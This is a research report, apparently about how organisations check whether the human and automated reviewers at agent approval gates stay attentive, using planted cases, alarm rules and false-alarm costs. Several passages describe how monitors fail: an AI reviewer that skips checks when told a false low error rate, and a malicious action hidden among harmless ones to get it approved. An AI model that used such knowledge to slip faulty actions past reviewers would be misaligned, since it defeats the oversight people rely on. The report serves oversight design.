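Screeners who caught more planted images also did better on covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. Screeners found 79% of the items overall, so on a typical test, a screener one standard deviation above average would have about an 85% chance of finding the item, and one equally far below would have about a 72% chance.

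That relationship is useful, but the difficulty of the test mattered far more than the person's score. The odds of finding an item were 88% lower in the hardest tests than in the easiest, though the airport's quality team reviewed each test's difficulty after it knew the result, which may exaggerate the difference. Screeners also caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a manager who reads a 90% score on planted images as a 90% chance of stopping a real attack will be too optimistic.

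The study leaves the manager's question about decline mostly open. Each planted score covered up to a year around the covert test, so a two-month lapse would barely change it, and each screener had only 2.5 covert tests on average. Most of the relationship between the two scores probably comes from some screeners being better than others. Covert tests also aren't real attacks, and there have been too few real attacks to check either measure against.

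Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between scores on planted items and covert tests in one set of data and no correlation in another. The lack of correlation in the second set may mean little, because if true catch rates have a standard deviation of five points and each person takes two or three covert tests, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only about 0.2 with the results. With so few tests, each person's results are mostly luck, and the same is true of a reviewer's results on a few real faulty actions.

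Another reason for doubt is that planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners judge a random sample of 600 of these images from an airport. The screeners thought 24% contained visible flaws, such as a bomb floating at an odd angle, and 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The researchers worried that screeners might start to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

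In the later experiment from the same research group, misaligned images barely changed the overall catch rate. This suggests that screeners don't catch more planted images than real items mainly because the planted ones look fake. Planted images may be easier to find, since the software places them in bags at random while someone hiding a real item chooses where to put it.

### Rare faults and the attention they get

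Even a perfectly realistic planted case changes the reviewer's work by making faults more common. Psychologists have known since a 2005 paper by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a weapon from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of weapons that people missed.

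Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before reporting one. When targets became rare, the criterion rose sharply and sensitivity hardly changed. In the usual model, with sensitivity $d$ and criterion $c$,

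$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2} - c\right) \qquad\qquad \text{wrongful rejection rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d}{2} - c\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a reviewer who catches 90% of faulty actions and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones while faults are common. If faults become rare and $c$ rises by 0.5, the reviewer catches only 78% and wrongly rejects 1.6%. This reviewer can recognise a faulty action as well as before, but needs more convincing.

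The effect was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because repeatedly hearing that nothing was there led them to expect nothing. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. However, small studies reported larger effects, which is a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also notes that some misses in laboratory tasks are hasty button presses. Those should matter less at a gate where a reviewer has days to decide.

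The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so cancer was now common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers in everyday work than in the later session. The settings also differed in other ways, such as that nobody's treatment depended on the later session.

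Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which newly trained airport screeners behaved similarly. They searched five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

Most laboratory studies of rare targets use 2% to 5% as the low rate and about 50% as the high one. Four planted cases a month would move a reviewer at the example gate from the low rate to the high one. The resulting score would measure how well the reviewer performs when expecting faults. It may be accurate as long as the tests continue, because the reviewer will also be expecting faults when a real one arrives. If the tests stop, the manager could mistake a change in the reviewer's criterion for flagging actions for a decline in attention.

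#### Planted cases mostly help with faults like themselves

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for the letter T among Ls. Of 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained a T. Adding 50 displays with planted Ts raised the overall share to 25%, about the share that one planted case a month produces at the example gate. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the planted ones were included.

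In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this result, as people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter Becker and colleagues had planted most often. Telling people about the planted targets afterwards was not essential, though it seemed to help them find the less frequently planted letter.

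If an organisation plants mostly file deletions, its reviewers may become very good at catching bad deletions and no better at catching a wrong payment. Their score on planted cases would then rise more than their catch rate on real ones. For an approval gate, this is more worrying than planted cases that look fake. Letters are much simpler than an agent's requests, though, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples could teach people to look for a whole category, such as weapons.

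Any one kind of fault is also rarer than faults in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a search game in which players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the example gate, a kind of fault that accounts for one in fifty faulty actions makes up 0.1% of all actions and would appear about once in 20 years.

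Making faults more common could also lead reviewers at a gate to wrongly reject more actions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an earlier series of seven attempted remedies for the prevalence effect. It reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but that they also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

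### AI reviewers and the error rate they expect

An automated monitor hasn't spent a long day reviewing safe requests, but its instructions can still affect how often it expects problems. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another AI model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of them. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

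When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but almost always checked either everything or nothing. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or higher, it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% and told it that the rate was 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of the reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was told the correct rate, none got through. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

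This resembles the prevalence effect in that a reviewer who expects few errors misses more of them, but the cause is different. The model was following the costs in its instructions, and it couldn't learn from earlier cases because each review was a separate session. Lijo also notes that the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers miss more errors when errors really are rare, because there were no faulty drafts at the 2% rate and only one at 5%.

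The result is still a warning about replaying stored cases to an automated monitor. If the monitor is told that the fault rate is 30% in the replay but 2% at the live gate, it could catch nearly every fault in the replay and check almost nothing in use. The same could happen if an organisation includes planted cases in the fault record it gives the monitor. A monitor that remembers earlier requests might also learn from planted cases that faults are common, as people do.

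In this experiment, one everyday signal, whether the model had looked up a figure that exposed the error, was a good predictor of whether it corrected the error. In the three groups of reviews that compared true and false error rates, the model corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it had looked up such a figure, and all 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it hadn't. For a monitor like this one, someone could use a log of lookups to detect inattention before any real miss, at least for faults that a single lookup can expose.

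### People who check and still miss

Human reviewers can look at the right evidence and fail to understand it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), 36 participants each did six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that passed all the visible tests. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 usable tasks with a defect, but produced evidence that could have exposed it in only 35. In five of those 35, they saw the evidence but didn't recognise the problem. They fixed 28 defects in all.

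A manager who counted checks would therefore have judged nearly everyone attentive. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

Self-ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others. This supports comparing reviewers with their own past, although they would probably soon stop rating themselves honestly if the ratings affected their jobs.

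Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, a gap that had not appeared when the researchers piloted the tasks. At those rates, these participants would miss two planted cases in a row about 85% of the time if both were as hard as the hardest task, and about 6% of the time if both were like the easiest. If scores drop when an organisation plants a new kind of case, it should check whether the case is harder before it suspects the reviewer of inattention.

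In the same study, attention also seemed to fade quickly after a failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is very uncertain. If the pattern holds at approval gates, telling reviewers that they missed a planted case may make them more attentive to the next request but do little for the one after that. Their score on a planted case right after such feedback would then overstate how attentive they usually are.

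### An experiment at approval gates

None of these studies followed reviewers of irreversible agent actions and compared their scores on planted cases with how they handled real faults. Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Several organisations could together run 200 gates like the example gate for a year and choose 100 of them at random to receive four planted cases a month. At all 200 gates, the software would log how long reviews took and which records reviewers opened.

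A second reviewer, unknown to the first, checks every approved action before it runs, so a miss does no harm and the organisations can let a reviewer with poor scores keep reviewing. Independent judges who don't know the verdicts then decide which of the real actions were faulty. The judges need to see both the approved and the rejected actions, for the same reason as in blind second review.

The 200 gates would receive about 480 real faulty actions in the year, or 240 in each group. That is enough to reliably distinguish a 90% catch rate in one group from 80% in the other, and so to show whether planted cases make reviewers substantially better or worse at catching real faults.

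The group with planted cases would also show whether the scores predict attention to real actions. If the scores mark one reviewer in ten as inattentive at any given time, about 24 real faulty actions would reach those reviewers during the year. They would miss about 12 if the scores measure attention to real actions and marked reviewers catch only half, but two or three if the scores measure nothing relevant and everyone catches 90%. A year would be too short to detect smaller declines reliably. Reviewers who had fallen to 80% would miss about five of the 24, which could easily happen by chance even if they still caught 90% on average.

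The other 100 gates have no planted cases to alter reviewers' expectations, so they can be used to test whether everyday signals, such as short review times or unopened records, predict real misses. If these signals do, an organisation could rely on them without inventing faults. In a second year, half of the gates with planted cases could stop using them. If the catch rate for real faults then fell only at those gates, that would mean the planted cases had been keeping reviewers attentive.

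An organisation can run most of this experiment on copies of an automated monitor. It could mix faulty actions that agents have actually attempted with sound ones, so that the faulty ones make up 5% of requests in one run and 50% in another. It could also vary the fault rate stated in the monitor's instructions. Running the requests both in separate sessions and in one long session would show whether a monitor that remembers earlier requests becomes less careful when most of them are safe.

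## What a false alarm costs under each method

After a false alarm, somebody investigates a reviewer who is still doing the job properly. The investigator has to collect the reviewer's recent decisions, work out which were right and talk to the reviewer. If the organisation closes the gate during the investigation, the agent's work waits. Colleagues may lose trust in the reviewer. A manager who has dealt with several false alarms will probably take the next alarm less seriously, even if it is real.

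### The cost formula

Factories face the same choice when they decide how readily a quality chart should stop production. According to *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model* (Simpson and Keats, 1994), A. J. Duncan published the first full cost model for such charts in 1956. Lorenzen and Vance generalised it in 1986 to any chart whose detection delay and time between false alarms are known. *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts* develops a version for pass-or-fail data, such as a reviewer's catches and misses. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) builds on Lorenzen and Vance's model and includes a separate cost for searching for a cause when there is none.

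For an approval gate, the model reduces to

$$\text{monthly cost} \approx \frac{\text{cost of an investigation}}{\text{false-alarm interval}} + \frac{\text{detection delay} \times \text{monthly loss}}{\text{time between declines}}$$

The first term is the cost of investigating attentive reviewers, and the second is the cost of leaving inattentive ones in place. The formula leaves out the costs of investigating real declines and preparing the regular planted cases, because these costs are about the same under every alarm rule.

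Suppose the example gate receives four planted cases a month, the reviewer declines once every 24 months, and an investigation takes two person-days. Suppose also that each extra missed action costs 1,000 person-days, or about five people's work for a year. An inattentive reviewer misses 0.08 more real faulty actions a month than an attentive one, so each month of inattention costs 80 person-days. The run rules from sequential testing then compare as follows:

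| Alarm rule | False-alarm interval | Detection delay | Monthly cost of false alarms (person-days) | Monthly cost of delay (person-days) | Total | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 2.5 months | 2 weeks | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Two misses in a row | 27.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.07 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 53% |
| Three misses in a row | 23 years | 3.5 months | 0.01 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 92% |

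Raising an alarm at every miss leads to the smallest loss because the loss from an investigation is so small compared with the loss from a missed action. If a false alarm uses up more than about nine person-days, the two-in-a-row rule becomes better. A closed gate or the resignation of a good reviewer could easily add that much. Three in a row becomes the best rule only if a false alarm uses up more than about 200 person-days.

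*Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) argues that Lorenzen and Vance's formula is wrong for charts that carry evidence over from one sample to the next. The two-in-a-row rule carries evidence over, so if a decline begins just after an ordinary miss, the alarm takes four planted cases on average instead of six. But only about one decline in ten begins that way, so the average delay is 5.8 cases and the totals in the table barely change.

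A bigger simplification is that every month of delay causes the same loss. Some losses compound, for example when other agents build on a wrongly approved change. Halme and Koivunen describe Poor's version of the CUSUM, which is designed for losses that grow exponentially with delay. This version adds a constant to the score at every case. If the loss from delay grows by 10% per case, a miss adds 1.70 to the score instead of 1.61, and a catch subtracts 0.49 instead of 0.59, so three catches no longer offset a miss.

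### Alarms that people stop believing

Under the any-miss rule, about ten in eleven alarms are false. The formula assumes that somebody investigates every alarm as carefully as the first, which seems unlikely. If the manager acts on only one alarm in three, the average delay rises to 1.5 months, the same as under the rule that requires two misses in a row. The any-miss rule then comes to 5.3 person-days a month, which is no longer the lowest total.

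Woodall raised a similar objection to cost-based charts in 1986. Simpson and Keats report his argument that the cheapest settings may allow too many false alarms, which lead people to keep adjusting a process that was working well. Simpson and Keats suggest finding the cheapest design and then looking at designs that cost slightly more. In one of their examples, from a foundry, a design that cost 1.3% more nearly doubled the interval between false alarms, from 394 samples to 736, and cut the detection delay from 7.0 samples to 4.7.

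At the example gate, waiting for two misses in a row instead of one reduces false alarms for little extra work only if declines are rare. With a decline every 24 months, it doubles the person-days needed. With a decline every 100 months, the two-in-a-row rule takes 1.3 person-days a month, compared with 1.2 for the any-miss rule, and produces one eleventh as many false alarms. Reducing false alarms also matters more when declines are that rare, because only 2% of alarms are true under the any-miss rule, compared with 22% for two in a row and 74% for three.

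### Starting with a few more tests

Even with the two-in-a-row rule, an attentive reviewer who receives four planted cases a month has about an 89% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within five years. An organisation that treats each alarm as an accusation will therefore accuse nearly everyone. The usual solution is a graded response, in which an alarm leads first to a quick check and only later, if at all, to an investigation.

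Suppose that after any miss, the organisation plants four extra cases over the following week in place of the regular one, and investigates only if the reviewer misses at least two of them. An attentive reviewer misses at least two 5% of the time, and an inattentive one 69% of the time. Counting only full investigations, the false-alarm interval is about 53 months and the detection delay is 1.1 months. Both are better than under the two-in-a-row rule, and about 69% of investigations would find a real decline. The extra planted cases average fewer than two a month. If each takes less than about three quarters of a day to prepare, the whole scheme also takes less work than the two-in-a-row rule.

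The reviewer might notice the change, though. A gate that normally handles one real action a week would suddenly also receive four faulty requests, and a reviewer who has just heard about a miss will be careful for a while anyway. If possible, the organisation should hold back feedback until the extra cases are finished. A blind second review of the reviewer's recent approvals avoids the problem, because the reviewer can't change past decisions, but it finds few misses when the gate handles so few actions.

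The easiest check is of the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applies the method to maternity care, recommends starting every investigation with it, since a signal doesn't necessarily mean that performance has got worse. At a gate, the planted case may have been faulty in a way its author didn't intend, or the log may have recorded the wrong person.

The organisation also has to guard against bad approvals while it checks whether a flagged reviewer is inattentive. Adding a second approver for a few weeks provides that protection without halting approvals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers between tasks to prevent fatigue. If everyone rotates, moving a flagged reviewer to other work for a month doesn't single them out.

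Most of these difficulties disappear for an automated monitor, because nobody's reputation suffers and staff can follow up an alarm the same day by replaying stored cases. An any-miss rule therefore makes sense for a monitor if the stored cases include faults similar to the one missed.

#### How hospitals follow up alarms

Mortality monitoring in English hospitals uses a graded response. Imperial College London uses CUSUM charts to monitor deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures. Its staff review each alert and decide whether to send it to the hospital, and the national regulator then decides whether to ask for an investigation. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff sent hospitals 654 of 860 alerts between 2007 and 2016, and that the regulator pursued 154 of a sample of 204.

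Hospitals typically reviewed 24 patients' notes for each pursued alert and found care that could be improved in 69% of cases. Some of those alerts may still have been false, because a careful reading of 24 sets of notes would probably find something to improve in most hospitals, and there was no comparison group of hospitals without an alert. In 25% of cases, the hospitals thought failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes. In 14%, the only problem was how staff had coded the records.

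The regulator pursued 44% of alerts that followed another at the same hospital for the same condition within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. It may have had good reasons, such as an investigation already under way, but a repeated alert can also mean that nobody fixed the problem.

The process was also slow. Letters went out a median of 15 weeks after deaths crossed the threshold, and investigations that involved patients' notes took about a year. At the example gate, if the reviewer carried on alone while real alarms were followed up for a year, the loss would be 40 person-days a month, far more than under any of the alarm rules. A graded response therefore needs a deadline at each step.

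A false alarm can also look like a real problem that the manager fixed. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, found that the risk of death fell by an average of 61% in the nine months after an alert. But it started falling immediately, before most hospitals had received the letter notifying them. Some hospitals may have spotted the problem themselves, and others had probably had a run of bad luck that ended. Similarly, an attentive reviewer who misses two planted cases in a row will catch about 90% of the next ones whatever the manager does, so a manager who gives the reviewer a stern talk may wrongly conclude that it worked.

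### What sets off a false alarm under each method

Every method raises some false alarms by chance. Each also has a typical mistake that causes many more, and the easiest first check depends on which method raised the alarm.

The typical mistake with sequential tests is assuming the wrong baseline catch rate. If attentive reviewers catch only 80% of planted cases instead of the assumed 90%, the two-in-a-row rule gives false alarms nearly four times as often, and only about 24% of alarms are true. The organisation should check how other attentive reviewers do on the same cases before it questions the reviewer who triggered the alarm.

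A pessimistic prior can cause false alarms in Bayesian inference. Suppose a manager assumes a 2% monthly chance of a decline and raises an alarm when the probability of inattention passes 80%. In the earlier calculation with real cases five months apart, two misses in a row raise that probability to 89%, so the manager expects about one such alarm in nine to be false. If the true monthly chance is 0.2%, the probability after two misses is only 39%, and about six in ten of these alarms are false. Halme and Koivunen note that, in general, a Bayesian limit on the probability of a false alarm holds only if the prior is right, whereas a guaranteed false-alarm interval doesn't depend on when declines occur.

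With pooled records, a harder mix of cases can look like a decline. If a harder mix lowered the merged catch rate of twenty gates from 90% to 86%, as in the earlier example, the two-in-a-row rule would give a false alarm every 14.5 months instead of every 27.5. Each false alarm would also take more time, because it doesn't identify a reviewer. At two person-days for each of twenty people, the total would be 40 person-days. Shrinkage makes false alarms about individuals rarer.

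An unfair planted case is one that an attentive reviewer could reasonably approve, either because the gate doesn't show the necessary information or because people disagree about the action. If one planted case in ten is so unfair that everyone approves it, the two-in-a-row rule gives a false alarm about every eight months. Reviewers may often disagree about actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had three AI-simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. The three scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simulated reviewers are only a stand-in for people. An organisation can easily screen out disputed cases by having several colleagues judge each planted case before using it.

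Everyday behavioural signals give false alarms when the agent improves and its requests become quicker to review. If alarms go off for every reviewer in the same week, the manager should check for a recent model update, then use a few planted cases to rule out a shared decline in attention.

### False alarms across many gates

An organisation that plants four cases a month at each of its 50 gates and uses the two-in-a-row rule would get about 1.8 false alarms a month, or 22 a year. Real declines would produce another two alarms a month. If the organisation used only real faulty actions, it would get about one false alarm a year across all 50 gates, but it would take an average of 30 months to detect each decline.

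False alarms multiply in the same way, on a larger scale, in Imperial's hospital system. Its designers thought that many false alarms would erode confidence in the tool, so they set the threshold to give each chart only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. But with about 135 hospital trusts and 122 charts for each, Cecil and colleagues estimated that up to 17 alerts a year could come from chance alone, or up to 19% of all the alerts in their three-year study.

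A stricter threshold for every gate would reduce false alarms but miss more real declines. The standard strict method, the Bonferroni correction, sets each test's threshold by dividing the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* considers this too conservative for comparing hundreds of surgeons and suggests instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls controlling this rate a way of managing resources as well as a statistical safeguard, because it limits how much of their time investigators spend on false alarms.

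Benjamini and Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. For each reviewer, the organisation calculates a p-value, the chance that an attentive reviewer would do at least as badly. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ reviewers from smallest to largest, and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. It then flags the $k$ reviewers with the smallest p-values.

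Suppose each of 50 reviewers has judged 12 planted cases in a quarter. Two reviewers missed six, two missed five, three missed four, and everyone else missed fewer.

| Misses out of 12 | Reviewers | p-value | Flagged at 5% with no correction | Flagged with a false discovery rate of 10% | Flagged by Bonferroni at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes | No |
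| 4 | 3 | 2.6% | Yes | No | No |

A reviewer could object that being flagged depends on other reviewers' records as well as their own. Someone who missed five cases is flagged here only if at least two other reviewers did as badly or worse. This makes sense for deciding where to send investigators, because several bad records together suggest real declines, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

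Solomon, Kasza and Moran (2014), in *Identifying unusual performance in Australian and New Zealand intensive care units*, applied false discovery rate control to data on 523,462 patients in 144 units. They first set aside units that looked unusual and estimated normal performance from the rest, so the outliers wouldn't inflate the variation counted as normal. With a false discovery rate of 5%, they flagged seven units, all for high mortality. Ordinary 5% limits would flag about seven of 144 units even if all were normal.

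#### Watching continuously

The intensive care study looked back at a fixed set of data, so its guarantee does not extend to a manager who watches every gate continuously and acts at the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any method with a finite false-alarm interval has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. If no reviewer's attention ever declines, the method still raises an alarm eventually, and every alarm up to that point is false.

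They propose limiting the error in proportion to how long the monitoring lasts, a measure they call error over patience. If an organisation expects to monitor for a year before acting and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% by then, the limit is 10% divided by the 48 planted cases each gate receives in that year. Their procedure keeps a score for every gate, such as the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, and requires less evidence per gate when several have high scores at once. With 50 gates, a reviewer who is the only one with a high score would need to reach 24,000, which takes six misses in a row after a long run of catches. If five reviewers had high scores at once, each would need only 4,800, or five misses in a row. Two misses in a row give a score of about 61.

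That is very strict for an organisation whose first response to an alarm is a few more tests. A single inattentive reviewer would take roughly five months to reach 24,000. Fixed quarterly reviews with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure are simpler, and the guarantee holds at each review date if reviewers' results are independent. However, the next review comes an average of a month and a half after a decline begins.

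### Monitoring family doctors after Shipman

The public inquiry into Harold Shipman's murders commissioned a trial to see whether CUSUM charts could detect another doctor like him. *Following Shipman* (2003) used deaths among family doctors' patients in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. The charts signalled for 12 of the 1,009 doctors, including Shipman. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, an investigation of the other 11 found that many of their patients' deaths were in care homes, which probably explained the high death rates. About 8% of the alarms (one in 12) were therefore true, close to the 9% for the any-miss rule at the example gate.

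The researchers had tried to prevent this by widening the limits to allow for differences between doctors that they couldn't measure, because death rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjustment for patients' age. At a more sensitive setting, 33 doctors triggered an alarm, and Shipman's record was not the most extreme.

*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) describes the follow-up of five of the 11 GPs, all in West Sussex. Death rates among their patients were 45% to 139% above the local average, after adjustment for age and sex. Two experienced doctors read the notes of 153 patients who had died and considered whether they would have signed each death certificate. They found no evidence of poor practice. Over a third of the deaths had happened in nursing homes, and the GPs with the largest share of such deaths had the highest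 death rates.

The investigation at first made matters look worse. In 39 cases, neither of the two doctors was sure they would have signed, and in most of these the patient's history didn't clearly point to the recorded cause of death. This was because the notes lacked detail. An approval gate's records often lack detail too, so an investigator could easily mistake missing detail for inattentive reviewing.

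Billett and colleagues put the cost at several thousand pounds and doubted that local health organisations would have the money or expertise to do this routinely. They covered only one year for each doctor because looking at longer trends would have cost too much.

Later work cast more doubt on the scheme. From 2004, patients registered with a practice instead of an individual doctor, so any monitoring would have to cover whole practices. When researchers tried CUSUM charts on almost a thousand Scottish practices, the charts flagged between 15% and 28% of them, depending on the settings. In simulations, the charts reliably detected only a doctor who killed about ten patients a year, or about 30 over the three years of monitoring. The researchers also warned that years of false alarms would make people more likely to ignore a true one.

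The trial still has defenders. A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into baby deaths at a hospital, says that the chart would have drawn attention to Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, though the signal alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best similarly see such charts as a screening tool, to be followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. Eleven unnecessary investigations seem reasonable if they help stop a serial killer 18 months earlier, but they would be harder to justify for catching a reviewer who skims.

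### Seven tests of one hospital's heart transplants

In September 2000, St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of concern that more patients were dying. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten patients had died. *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2004) applied seven tests to all 371 of the hospital's transplants since 1986. The tests counted deaths within 30 days, and the main benchmark was a normal death rate of 15%.

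| Test | First signal (operation number) | Signal at the end of the series? | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average death rate differs from 15% | 16 | Yes | 17% |
| Death rate is above 20% | 19 | No | 28% |
| Eight deaths in any ten operations | 230 | No | 0.2% |
| Five deaths in a row | 230 | No | 2.3% |
| Wald's test, 15% against 20% | 56 | Yes | 5% |
| CUSUM | 57 | Yes | 11% |
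| Deaths compared with expected deaths, with control limits | 104 (a fall in deaths) | No | 25% |

All seven tests signalled at some point, but at the end of the series they were divided three to four. A manager who wanted to close the programme and a surgeon who wanted to keep it open could each have cited a test in support. The two simplest tests had the lowest chance of a false alarm, but they signalled only at operation 230. By the researchers' count, five of the last ten patients had died within 30 days, not eight.

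The figures in the last column apply only to a test chosen beforehand. Poloniecki and colleagues explain that if a hospital looks for a test after a bad run, nobody can calculate the chance of a false alarm. The same is true when a manager goes through a reviewer's record after hearing about a disastrous approval. It is much safer to write down the alarm rule before the gate goes into use.

The benchmark was also uncertain. Published estimates of the national death rate for heart transplants ranged from 9% to 12.3%, and excluding St George's lowered one of them from 12.1% to 10.7%. The hospital's overall rate of 21% looks considerably worse against a benchmark that low than it did against 15%.

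St George's did its last heart transplant in October 2000. Poloniecki and colleagues warn that without regular monitoring, a run of poor results will eventually come and may interrupt a service, and that a later inquiry may not be able to repair the damage. They recommend that each hospital have a standing group to monitor all deaths as they occur. A similar group for approval gates could agree on the rules beforehand and would learn how much results vary by chance.

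### The attention that testing uses up

Planted cases and extra checks also take up reviewers' attention. Each one adds to the repeated requests that, according to Reid and colleagues, gradually make reviewers less careful.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* quantifies this with a simulation. Its reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. The simulation varies how many of the 125 agent actions go to this reviewer, and the rest run automatically.

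| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending everything to the reviewer was always less safe than sending about two thirds. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time.

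These results come from a formula rather than from observing reviewers. The paper assumes that reviewers become less reliable as their load increases and sets the rate of decline, so it was bound to find a point beyond which more review does harm. That point is unknown for real reviewers.

We can still use the model to see when planted cases might do more harm than good. Suppose one person reviews for all 50 gates and gets four real and four planted requests a month from each. That makes 400 requests a month, or 20 each working day. If the reviewer can handle ten a day and starts fresh each morning, adding the planted cases lowers average reliability from 100% to 94.5%. About ten real faulty actions arrive each month across the 50 gates, so the planted cases would cause about 0.55 extra misses a month.

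An inattentive reviewer at all 50 gates would miss four more faulty actions a month than an attentive one. With a decline every 24 months, the planted cases would have to shorten the detection delay by more than 3.3 months to prevent more misses than they cause. If somebody discovers each real miss promptly, they couldn't do this, because ten real faulty actions a month are enough for the two-in-a-row rule to detect the decline in under three weeks. A reviewer with a single gate and eight requests a month would stay far below capacity, so in this model the planted cases wouldn't reduce the reviewer's reliability.
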